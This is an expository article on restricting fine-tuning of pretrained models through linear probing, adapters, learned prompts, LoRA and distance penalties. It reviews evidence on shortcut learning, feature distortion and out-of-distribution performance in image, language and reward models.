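# Modularisation as regularisation: restricting what fine-tuning can change in a pretrained model

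## The argument for restricting change, and the methods it concerns

Most machine-learning models go through two rounds of training. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a large and varied collection of text or images, usually on an exercise that needs no human labels, such as predicting a missing word. In fine-tuning, they or their customers train the same network further on a much smaller set of examples from one task, such as answering questions about a passage or sorting X-rays. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "foundation model" for a network that people adapt to many tasks in this way.

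Fine-tuning can change the whole network or only a small part of it. Modularisation as regularisation is the idea that changing less has benefits beyond efficiency. A regulariser is a constraint on training meant to improve results on data the network has not seen. Here the constraint either confines what the network learns from the task to a small separate module or keeps the whole network close to its pretrained state.

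### Representations and shortcuts

Each layer of a network outputs a vector, a list of numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. These vectors are the network's internal features. The pretrained representation of an input is the set of features the network computes for it after pretraining and before any adaptation. An image network, for example, learns some features that respond to fur and others that respond to wheels or grass.

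Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, Φ₀, and lets every one of them change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as the model has parameters. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that is 175 billion entries.

Task data often allow a network to succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose someone fine-tunes an image network to recognise cows, and nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. A network that detects grass will label these photographs correctly but fail on a cow on a beach. Grass is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task itself. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many failures of this kind in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

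More photographs from the same source cannot reveal that the network is detecting grass, because grass predicts the right answer in them too. Researchers call test data in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same process as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Geirhos and colleagues show the difference with a toy network that they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape, the rule a person would have chosen, would have fitted the training pictures equally well, as would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

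Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. So restricting what a network can compute may remove a shortcut altogether, but the restriction has to match the shortcut, since a convolutional network could still have counted white pixels.

### What each method trains

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning covers any method that trains a small share of parameters and freezes the rest, leaving them unchanged. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for such methods, describes their general form as holding the pretrained parameters Θ fixed and training a small set Φ to minimise the error on the task data. Φ may be new parameters or a subset of the old ones.

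Linear probing is the simplest case. The experimenter replaces the pretrained network's last layer with a new one that predicts the label, and trains only that layer. Training can therefore change how the network combines its pretrained features, but not the features themselves. With d features and K possible labels, the new layer has about K × d weights.

The remaining methods act deeper inside the model and have mostly been studied in the Transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. A Transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block consists mainly of an attention sub-layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward sub-layer, which processes each position separately.

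Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small networks called adapters into each block, one after the attention sub-layer and one after the feed-forward sub-layer. An adapter reduces a vector of d numbers to m, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result back to d, so m sets the adapter's size. Houlsby and colleagues froze the attention and feed-forward weights. They trained the adapters, a new classification layer and the original network's layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale vectors inside the block. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to the field, adapters can match full fine-tuning with less than 4% of the parameters.

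A learned prompt leaves the network itself unchanged. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze all of T5, a Google language model, and placed a few trainable vectors in front of the input, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. Training adjusts these vectors, which need not correspond to any real word, until the frozen model gives the right answers. For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, put trainable vectors at every layer instead of only at the input, which required training about 0.1% as many parameters as the model has. Lester and colleagues point out that adapters change the function the network computes, while a prompt keeps the function and adds to its input.

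LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the weight matrices themselves, but only in a restricted form. In the notation of Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, it replaces a pretrained matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)AB

where W has d rows and k columns, A is d × r and B is r × k. (Hu and colleagues write the product as BA, with the letters swapped.) Training changes A and B and leaves W fixed. The number r is the rank, which the user chooses to be far smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that scales the update. When a vector comes in, B reduces it to r numbers and A expands those to d numbers, which the method adds to the normal output of W. The update can therefore respond to at most r independent directions in the input and push the output along at most r directions. At the start of training B is zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact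 copy of the pretrained one.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a typical size in a model with 7 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. At r = 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. For a d × d matrix, the share is 2r/d, so in this example A and B together have as many entries as W when r = 2048.

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Biderman and colleagues describe adapting the feed-forward matrices as well as best practice by 2024. After training, the user can add the product of A and B to W and discard the two matrices, which makes the adapted model exactly as fast as the original. An adapter has to stay in place as an extra layer. In Hu and colleagues' timings of GPT-2, adapters slowed the model by 20 to 30% when it handled one short text at a time.

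### The argument in steps

Researchers developed these methods mostly to save memory and storage. Hu and colleagues used LoRA at rank 4 to cut the file needed for each GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They expected this to work because they guessed that the changes a task requires have a low "intrinsic rank", and their reasoning did not involve robustness. Li and Liang did suggest that preserving parameters from general-purpose pretraining might help a model generalise to unfamiliar topics. They saw gains of that sort but called the reason an open question. Lester and colleagues proposed an explanation. They argued that if training cannot change the core of the model, it cannot alter the model's general understanding of language, so the model is less able to memorise particular words and spurious correlations in the task data.

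Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Pretraining on broad data gives a model features that are useful well beyond any one dataset.
2. The data for a particular task contain shortcuts.
3. Unrestricted training reshapes the features to fit those shortcuts.
4. A small module on a frozen model cannot reshape the features, so it must reuse what is already there.
5. The restricted model therefore generalises better to new kinds of data.

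Each step can be tested with a different kind of evidence. The claim that pretrained features are broadly useful (step 1) fails for any task that needs features pretraining never produced, and freezing only hurts performance on such a task. Bommasani and colleagues cite findings that pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, gives large models little benefit on medical images.

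Few people would deny that task data often contain shortcuts (step 2), and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets are full of them. But a particular dataset may contain none, and if full fine-tuning on it still does worse than a small module on OOD data, shortcuts are not the explanation. Experimenters can ensure that a dataset contains a shortcut by planting a cue themselves.

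Comparing a model's features before and after training can show whether unrestricted training reshapes them (step 3). *LIFT+* (2025) makes this comparison for CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, using image datasets in which many classes have few examples. Full fine-tuning and the lightweight methods separated the classes about equally well, but only full fine-tuning distorted the pattern of distances among images within a class. This supports half of step 3, because it shows that full fine-tuning reshapes features but not that the new shape follows a shortcut. Features could also suffer for other reasons, such as feature distortion, in which training changes features along the directions present in its data and leaves the others unchanged, so that the two no longer fit together.

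The claim that a small module must reuse what the pretrained model already has (step 4) looks like the weakest step, for two reasons. One is that, in the cow example, a good pretrained image network already has features for grass, because grass is worth recognising, and a linear probe can put all its weight on them even when the network is frozen. If an experiment showed a frozen model relying on a shortcut as heavily as a fully fine-tuned one, the argument would fail at this step, even if every earlier step held.

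The other reason is that small modules can hold new information. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a module smaller than most of those above. Their "shift adapter" adds one vector per layer, the same for every input. It learned a letter cipher and a lookup table of words as well as LoRA did, and the pretrained model could not have known either rule because both were arbitrary. The frozen model supplied the ability to use a table, but the table came from the fine-tuning data. If a module of that size can store a table, it can presumably store a spurious rule.

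OOD test scores test the conclusion (step 5) directly, and a restricted model that scores no better than a fully fine-tuned one counts against it. A better score is harder to interpret, because the restricted model might just be better at the task everywhere. Some researchers therefore look at effective robustness, the OOD performance beyond what a model's ID performance predicts. The conclusion might also be true for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. Bommasani and colleagues describe work on a special case in which a frozen model does part of the job, so the trainable part can be simpler and generalises better both ID and OOD. They wrote in August 2021 that, beyond that case, it was "poorly understood in general why freezing parameters seems to improve OOD performance".

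### Three ways to restrict change

To change a model only a little, a fine-tuning method can limit how many parameters it updates, which ones it updates, or how far the model moves from its pretrained state. Most methods combine some of these limits.

| Method | How many parameters it trains | Which ones | Limit on how far the model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all | every layer | none |
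| Linear probing | about K × d | a new last layer | features cannot move at all |
| Adapters | under 4% | new layers inside each block | none |
| Learned prompts | 0.1% or less | vectors at the input or at each layer | weights stay fixed; no limit on the effect |
| LoRA | 0.78% of a 4096 × 4096 matrix at r = 16 | an update to chosen matrices | rank, but not size |
| Penalty on distance | all | every layer | a cost that grows with distance |

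Modules with the same number of parameters can give quite different results depending on where they sit in the model. Li and Liang compared prefixes and adapters in GPT-2, each with 0.1% as many parameters as the model, on writing short descriptions of data tables. Prefixes scored 4.1 points higher on average in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts. A result attributed to small modules in general may therefore depend on where the particular module tested was placed.

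How far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point is a separate matter from the rank of the update or the number of parameters changed. LoRA caps the rank of the update but not its size. Multiplying every entry of A by a hundred makes the update a hundred times larger without changing its rank. Full fine-tuning with a low learning rate, stopped early, can alter every parameter and hardly move the model. Because LoRA's formula does not guarantee that the model stays close to its starting point, Biderman and colleagues present this as a hypothesis.

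Training only a few parameters can still change a model's behaviour substantially. Gröger and colleagues tested the shift adapter on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks with 18 language models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the shift adapter has about 40,000 parameters, against 9.2 million for LoRA at rank 8. Averaged over all models and tasks, accuracy was 0.620 before adaptation, 0.746 with the shift adapter and 0.745 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning reached 0.718 under the same procedure. One fixed vector can have this much effect because every later layer processes it together with the input, so the same shift affects different inputs differently.

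They had arrived at the shift adapter by taking LoRA's effect apart. For each input x they computed the difference between the adapted and the original model's internal vectors,

F(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x),

and split it into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with x. The average accounted for 83% of the change, measured by squared length. When they replaced what LoRA adds at each matrix with its average, the model kept 85% of LoRA's gain in accuracy. When they removed the average and kept the remainder, it still retained 61%. The two figures sum to well over 100%, so the shared push is enough for most of the gain without being strictly necessary for it. Full fine-tuning looked much the same, with 81% of its change in the average, which sits awkwardly with the picture of unrestricted training as a wholesale rebuilding of features.

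Gröger and colleagues infer that the pretrained model already holds most of the ability a task needs and that adaptation switches it on. Their tasks used the benchmarks' own evaluation data, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about OOD performance. If they are right about the mechanism, step 4 gains some support, since a tiny module would be using abilities the model already has. But the model also learns much from pretraining that nobody would want to switch on, and a tiny module could switch that on too.

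### Three outcomes that come apart

People credit restriction with three benefits. First, the model may forget less, meaning that it keeps more of its abilities outside the fine-tuning task. Researchers measure this by rerunning tests that the model passed before fine-tuning. Second, it may be more accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) data for the fine-tuning task. Third, it may rely less on shortcuts, but testing this requires data in which the shortcut cue is removed or reversed.

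Linear probing shows how much these can differ. Replacing the new last layer with the old one restores the original model intact, so nothing has been lost. The same probe may still have labelled every cow by the grass. A network can also rely on a shortcut and have high OOD accuracy. Photographs from another country, taken with another camera, are OOD, but if the cows in them also stand on grass, a network that detects grass will do well.

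Forgetting is the easiest of the three to reduce and the weakest test of the argument. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model which changes less forgets less, and ask instead how much a model forgets for a given amount of learning. Less forgetting for the same amount of learning would help anyone who wants to keep a model's other abilities, but it would not solve the cow problem.

Restricting fine-tuning could even increase reliance on shortcuts. Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones (simplicity bias), and the simplest feature in a dataset is often the shortcut. If recognising a cow by its shape takes more adjustment than a small module can make, and recognising grass takes almost none, the module will rely on grass, whereas full fine-tuning might have had the capacity to learn the cow's shape.

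## Training only the last layer, tested on ten image shifts

Linear probing trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged, which makes it about as severe as a restriction on fine-tuning can be. If keeping those features helps a model on new kinds of data, a linear probe should show it. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared probing with full fine-tuning on ten image shifts, in which the test images differ from the training images in a known way. Probing usually did better on the shifted images. Their explanation is feature distortion, which doesn't involve shortcuts, so the result supports the conclusion of the argument for restriction (step 5) for a different reason from the one the argument gives.

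### The shifts and the scores

The shifts range from drastic to barely noticeable. In DomainNet, the model trains on sketches of objects, and the OOD test uses photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. In Living-17, the model sorts animals into 17 categories, and the species differ between training and test. The training images for "bear" show black bears and sloth bears, while the OOD images show brown bears and polar bears. In FMoW, the model trains on satellite images of North America and is tested on images of Africa and Europe. CIFAR-10.1 is at the mild end. Its makers collected it by almost the same procedure as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

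Kumar and colleagues picked pretrained models whose features suited the data. For CIFAR-10, Living-17 and the similar Entity-30, they used a ResNet-50 convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, using MoCo-v2. For the satellite images, they used a network pretrained on unlabelled satellite images. They used CLIP for DomainNet and for ImageNet, which has four OOD test sets.

Each network received a new last layer, or head. For full fine-tuning, the experimenters tried six learning rates (three on ImageNet) and used accuracy on held-out ID images to choose the rate and when to stop. For probing, they fitted a regularised logistic regression to the frozen features and also chose its settings on ID images. They made these choices without OOD images, like someone who does not know what new data the model will be used on. They averaged results over three runs, except on ImageNet,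 where they did one run.

They also tried probing then fine-tuning, which trains the head alone first, then fine-tunes the whole model starting from that head. Practitioners already used this method occasionally, though not to improve OOD accuracy.

| Method | Average ID | Average OOD | Living-17 ID | Living-17 OOD | CIFAR-10 (ID) | CIFAR-10.1 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 77.8 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
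| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 96.5 | 82.2 | 91.8 | 82.7 |
| Probing then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 97.8 | 82.6 | 97.5 | 93.5 |

On average, full fine-tuning scored 2.2 percentage points higher than probing on ID images and 6.9 points lower on OOD images. Living-17 follows this pattern, but CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are exceptions. Each is a close copy of the dataset the model trained on, so a method that does better on the original will probably do better on the copy.

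Probing's average lead comes mostly from three of the ten test sets, all with CLIP models. It led by 24.2 points on DomainNet and by about 18 on two of the ImageNet test sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Over the other seven, its average lead is only about 1.2 points. On DomainNet, probing also scored higher on ID images, 89.4 to 84.5, so some of its lead there comes from being better at the task overall. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, at around 20,000 images, may have been too small for full fine-tuning.

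Elsewhere the gain looks like effective robustness. Probing usually had lower ID accuracy than fine-tuning but higher OOD accuracy, whereas ID accuracy alone would predict lower OOD accuracy. To compare the combined method with plain fine-tuning at equal ID accuracy, Kumar and colleagues took a checkpoint from each that scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10. They tested both on STL, a different collection of photographs with nearly the same classes. Probing then fine-tuning scored 90.2%, and plain fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

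On ImageNet, full fine-tuning trained on randomly cropped and flipped images while the other two methods used plain ones, which could have favoured probing. Kumar and colleagues reran full fine-tuning on plain images, and its accuracy fell both ID and OOD, so this difference does not explain the gap. The ranking of the methods is less certain than the averages suggest. With CLIP's vision transformer on Living-17, probing alone scored 87.6% OOD and the combined method 86.1%, and a later replication on CIFAR-10 found yet another order.

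### Feature distortion in a linear model

To explain the results, Kumar and colleagues analysed a network simple enough for proofs. It has two layers and no nonlinear functions. A matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a head v turns the features into a prediction, vᵀBx. Pretraining supplies B. Given training inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix X, with labels Y, fine-tuning reduces the squared error

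L(v, B) = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖²

by gradient descent on both v and B. The gradient for the feature matrix is

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

The last factor in this expression is X, so every row of the gradient is a combination of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of these inputs, then Xu = 0, so the gradient multiplied by u is zero and the features Bu stay the same however long training lasts. Features along the directions that the training data cover keep changing until the model fits the labels, and this uneven change results in feature distortion.

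This causes harm when a single head cannot use both kinds of feature correctly, which is usually the case because the head and the features change together. The gradient for the features B contains the head v, and vice versa. With very small training steps, the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant throughout training, so if the head grows, the features must change too.

A two-dimensional example shows the damage. Each input is two numbers and the correct answer is their sum, so the true weights are (1, 1). Suppose pretraining has already found the right direction, with the single feature B = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.707, 0.707). The head v is one number and starts at 0. The only training example is x = (1, 0), with label y = 1.

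Linear probing changes only v. Getting the example right requires v × 0.707 = 1, so v = √2 ≈ 1.414. The model's overall weights are then vB = (1, 1), and it answers every input correctly, including inputs unlike any in training.

Full fine-tuning changes v and the first entry of B, called B₁. It cannot change the second entry, because the second number in the only training input is zero. The quantity v² − B₁² keeps its starting value of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and training stops when vB₁ = 1. Substituting 1/v for B₁ gives

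v² − 1/v² = −0.5, so v ≈ 0.884 and B₁ ≈ 1.132.

The model now correctly predicts 1 for (1, 0). For (0, 1), where the right answer is also 1, it predicts 0.884 × 0.707, or about 0.62. Fine-tuning made the feature more sensitive to the first input, so a smaller head was enough to fit the training example. The feature's sensitivity to the second input didn't change, so the smaller head makes the prediction for (0, 1) too low. That prediction climbs steadily from 0 to 0.62 during fine-tuning, so stopping earlier would leave it even further from 1.

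If fine-tuning starts from the probed head, v = √2, the model already fits the training example with zero error. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the parameters don't change.

This example contains no shortcut. The first input is a legitimate part of the answer, and the training data contain no information about the second. Unrestricted training reshapes the features, as in step 3 of the argument, but it does so to fit correct labels and still does worse on new data.

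### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem extends the example to inputs and features of any size, provided that the training data span fewer directions than the inputs have. It requires that the pretrained features be close to the ideal ones, that the OOD data include directions the training data don't cover, and that the head start far from the correct one, as a random or zero head usually does. Under these conditions, the OOD error of full fine-tuning stays above a positive lower bound throughout training. The bound rises as the starting head gets worse and falls as the pretrained features get worse.

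The proof shows that fine-tuning from a bad initial head makes the model wrong either outside the span of the training data or inside it. Features outside the span don't change, so the model can be right there only if the head ends up close to the correct one. But a bad initial head has to change a lot to get that close, which also changes the features inside the span and makes the model wrong there.

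Linear probing avoids the dilemma. Kumar and colleagues prove that as the pretrained features approach perfection, probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. They also prove that fine-tuning does better on ID data whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because no head can then fit the data exactly using the frozen features, while full fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

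The theory gives much less support for probing then fine-tuning. The proof covers only perfect pretrained features, where the probed head is already correct and fine-tuning changes nothing, as in the example. Kumar and colleagues call this a first cut and say they could not find an upper bound on the error for imperfect features. Fine-tuning after probing can help only when the features are imperfect, so the evidence for the combined method is mainly experimental.

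### Checks on real networks

To test whether full fine-tuning had run too long, Kumar and colleagues chose the settings for both methods by OOD accuracy, so that fine-tuning could stop before it did harm. Fine-tuning's average rose to 61.3%, still well below the 67.1% for probing. The satellite dataset was the only one where this changed which method won, with 40.2% for fine-tuning and 37.1% for probing.

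They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features, using the distance between the network's feature vectors for each image before and after. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. When fine-tuning started from a probed head, the averages fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across five datasets and both forms of fine-tuning, ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was plain fine-tuning on the satellite images.

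The directions of these differences match the theory, but their sizes fit it less well. In Living-17, OOD features moved almost 90% as far as ID features, whereas in the linear model, features outside the training span should not move at all. Some shared movement is unsurprising, because photographs of brown and black bears presumably have most of their visual content in common. But it is hard to tell how much damage the remaining difference in movement could do.

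In models of atoms and their interactions, fine-tuning instead shifted OOD features more than ID features. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports that the feature distribution shifted by 3.75 for ID data and 6.54 for OOD data, which the paper interprets as overfitting. Training on several tasks at once reduced these shifts to 1.49 and 1.97. Keeping features near their pretrained state seems useful for both image and atomistic models, but fine-tuning does not always move ID features more.

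The condition about good features held up when Kumar and colleagues repeated Living-17 with MoCo-v1, an older network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning beat probing both ID (96% against 92%) and OOD (71% against 66%). Freezing therefore lowered OOD accuracy by five points on the same task where it had raised it by more than four with better features. Anyone deciding whether to freeze a model needs to know how good its features are for the task, and ID accuracy is only a rough guide to that.

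Several other remedies closed part of the gap on Living-17. Giving the head ten times the learning rate of the rest of the network raised OOD accuracy from about 78% to 80.4%, and penalising distance from the pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%. A tenfold learning rate for the head, v, also helps in the two-dimensional example, where it raises the final prediction for (0, 1) from 0.62 to about 0.87 because more of the adjustment happens in the head.

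Side-tuning is more directly relevant to modules. It freezes the pretrained network, trains a second network beside it, and adds their features together. Kumar and colleagues used another ResNet-50 as the second network, so side-tuning trained about as many parameters as full fine-tuning. It reached 81.0% OOD accuracy, close to linear probing's 82.2%, though its ID accuracy of 95.5% was the lowest of any method that used the pretrained network. Most of the OOD benefit on this dataset therefore came from leaving the original features unchanged and did not require a small number of trainable parameters.

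In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) compared ways for each party to adapt the shared model to its own data. Probing then fine-tuning consistently did best, and on DomainNet, greater feature distortion was correlated with larger drops in global performance. That correlation fits the theory, but heavy overfitting of any kind might also produce it.

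### When the task needs a new feature

The proof about probed heads assumes that pretraining has found every feature the task needs. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied the case where one is missing. Their networks have two layers with a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In their main simulation, the inputs had 500 dimensions, and the network started with 20 correct features and had to learn a twenty-first from 4,000 examples.

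Here a probed head is a flawed starting point. It is fitted while the new feature is missing, so it compensates by giving the 20 old features the wrong weights. Once the second stage begins to learn the new feature, those weights have to change back, and the old features change too because the head and features are again trained together. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that probing first only delays distortion.

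In the simulation, probing then fine-tuning did well at first, then got worse as it overfitted. It distorted the pretrained features about as much as plain fine-tuning. Probing alone avoided distortion, but its error stayed above a certain level because it could not learn the missing feature. The best results came from letting the head learn much faster than the features throughout training, or from penalising changes to the feature layer. Both methods needed many more passes through the data.

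For the first of these, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of examples needed grows with the size of the input and does not depend on how many features the network has already learned. A network trained from scratch would need at least on the order of that number times the number of features. The proof assumes idealised data, features at right angles to one another, and a head that learns infinitely faster than the rest of the network. Under these assumptions, a model can keep its old features and still learn a new one without permanently freezing any parameter.

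*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that training a whole vision transformer on a small target dataset often lowers performance noticeably, even when probing comes first.

### Language models, with and without a new head

Kumar and colleagues tested only image models. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a 2022 workshop abstract, extends the claim to BERT, an early Transformer language model, and to methods that train only prefixes or embedding layers. Tomihari and Sato (2024) did a fuller study in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, on 13 text-classification datasets. Each task required a new head, as in the image experiments. Probing then fine-tuning again beat plain fine-tuning ID and OOD, and it changed the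 features less.

Tomihari and Sato traced the smaller change to two causes. First, a probed head already makes fairly accurate predictions, which leaves less error for the features to correct. Second, a large head lets a small change in the features produce a large change in the output. In their approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the size of the head, but the resulting change in the output is proportional to the square of that size.

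Probing produces large heads. On RTE, a dataset where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the head's size (its norm) was 0.78 before training, 0.78 after plain fine-tuning and 31 after probing. Tomihari and Sato then varied the size of the starting head and found that larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features. The drawback is overconfidence. The largest gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on RTE was 64 percentage points after probing then fine-tuning, and 53 after plain fine-tuning. Rescaling the outputs afterwards reduced the gaps to 14 and 26 points.

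The same study suggests that a low-rank update may not avoid distortion by itself. Tomihari and Sato show that, in a linear model trained for a short period, LoRA behaves much like full fine-tuning except for a constant factor on the part that changes the features. The head's starting point also made a large difference when the update to the rest of the network was low-rank. On RTE, LoRA moved the features a distance of 10.6 with a new random head and 4.6 after probing. The analysis covers only one pass through the data and treats the network as nearly linear, so it may not describe a full training run.

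Most people who fine-tune a language model to write answers keep the output layer it learned in pretraining instead of adding a new head. That layer may suit the new task imperfectly, but it is far from random, so the theorem's third condition is much weaker. In the two-dimensional example, full fine-tuning predicts about 0.89 for (0, 1) when the head starts at 1.2, compared with 0.62 when it starts at 0. If a badly placed head is the main cause of the damage, probing first should help such models little.

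Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *FRAMES-VQA*. They adapted PaliGemma-3B, a Google model that answers written questions about images, to a standard set of questions about pictures. They then measured it on nine OOD sets with altered images, rephrased questions, unusual answers and other changes. The methods ranked differently than in the image experiments. Plain fine-tuning, which in this study meant LoRA, averaged 62.6% OOD, compared with 59.3% for probing then fine-tuning and 55.0% for probing alone. The model scored 37.2% before any adaptation.

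Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning was robust here because the model kept its structure and training objective from pretraining. This fits the explanation based on the head, but they also mention the architecture and the task as possible causes. Given the low score before adaptation, the pretrained features may also have been a poor match for these questions, in which case the theory would predict an advantage for fine-tuning anyway. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

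One of the nine sets contains questions chosen because a shortcut based on the image and the wording gives the wrong answer. Probing alone scored 61.7% on it and plain fine-tuning 71.7%. Probing was also 8 points behind on in-distribution data, so most of this 10-point gap reflects a weaker model overall. Even so, the result shows no sign that frozen features protected the model from shortcuts, as step 4 of the argument would suggest they should.

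A language model does get a new head when it is turned into a reward model, which scores possible responses by how much people would like them. Developers usually replace the language model's output layer with a randomly initialised head that produces a single number. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) started from the distortion theory. They kept the old output layer alongside the new head and trained it to keep generating text from the same features, so that the features had to remain useful for that task.

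With Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and 400,000 comparisons between responses, this raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on one OOD test and from 71.2% to 73.4% on another. ID accuracy rose by only about one point. Constraining the reward model's features helped only when they could still adapt to the task. Freezing the model completely and training a small nonlinear head gave the worst results, at 66.4% and 69.5% on the same two OOD tests.

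Even for reward models, the new head does not fully explain poor performance on new data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models that have a dedicated head with ones that derive the score from the language model's own output probabilities. The two kinds can share the same data, starting model and training objective. The models with a dedicated head generalised better, especially OOD, while the others often did worse when the wording of the responses shifted. The models without a dedicated head keep the pretrained output layer, so they avoid the random head that Kumar and colleagues blame, yet they generalised worse in this comparison.

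## Adapters and learned prompts in language models

Most of the early evidence that adapters and learned prompts help language models with new data dates from 2021. By then, adapters could roughly match full fine-tuning, but it was unclear whether a small module could ever do better, and on what kind of data.

### Small datasets and long training

In *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, He, Liu and colleagues (2021) first measured how far adapter tuning and full fine-tuning each move BERT's features. They ran the same sentences through the original model and a copy tuned with each method, then picked 5,000 tokens (words or word pieces) at random. At each layer of each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of these tokens, and they correlated each tuned model's similarities with the original's. A correlation of 1 would mean that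 the layer still arranges the tokens relative to one another exactly as it did before tuning.

The adapter-tuned model's features stayed closer to the original model's at every layer. Both methods changed the features most in the upper layers. He et al. describe this as less forgetting, but they measured changes in features, not lost abilities. The adapters still changed the features somewhat, even though every attention and feed-forward weight was frozen. Step 4 of the argument, that a small module cannot reshape the features, is therefore only partly true of adapters.

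Adapters improved accuracy mainly when training data were scarce. On four specialised classification tasks with 515 to 4,169 training examples, RoBERTa-base averaged 80.4 with adapters and 78.5 with full fine-tuning. On four tasks with at least 20,000 examples, the two methods scored about the same. He et al. explain that full fine-tuning overfits when examples are few, while capacity matters more when there are many.

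Smaller adapters were not always better. The adapters that averaged 80.4 had an internal width of 256, while those with a width of 64 averaged 77.2, below full fine-tuning. He and colleagues suspect that these texts, which came from fields such as biomedicine and computer science, take more parameters to learn because they are so unlike the pretraining data. Width made little difference on GLUE, a standard collection of English tasks, when each task was cut to 1,000 examples. In that test, BERT averaged 71.2 with the narrowest adapters and 69.9 with full fine-tuning.

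He and colleagues also trained for far longer than necessary, checking accuracy every 20 steps. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, they trained for 10,000 steps, or about 19 passes through the data. Adapters averaged 58.3 across all the checks and full fine-tuning averaged 54.3, but their best scores were almost identical, at 62.1 and 62.0. On the other three datasets, adapters were also ahead on average, and the best scores were within about half a point of each other. Much of the adapters' advantage here is therefore protection against training for too long, and someone who saves the best checkpoint would gain little from them.

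Adapters also protect against a badly chosen learning rate. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa often collapsed at rates above 0.00004, while adapters worked across the whole range up to 0.0001. A comparison at a single high learning rate will therefore favour adapters.

### New languages, topics and question sources

All of those tests were in-distribution. To test on unfamiliar data, He and colleagues trained XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages, on a task in English only and then tested it in other languages. The model's knowledge of Swahili or Japanese then comes only from pretraining, and the English task data cannot repair that knowledge if fine-tuning damages it.

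Adapters did better on all three tasks. Average scores outside English rose from 73.6 to 75.2 for labelling parts of speech, from 63.3 to about 66 for finding names, and from 78.6 to 79.4 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gain on names would be only about one point when compared with an earlier published run of full fine-tuning, which scored 64.9. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the gain in labelling parts of speech was about three points. Each task had at least 20,000 training examples, so a shortage of training data does not explain the gains.

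The English scores can be calculated from the averages with and without English. English scores hardly changed on the part-of-speech and name tasks, so the gains in other languages look like effective robustness. On the third task, accuracy rose by about 0.9 points both in English and in the other languages, which suggests that the model was slightly better in all of them.

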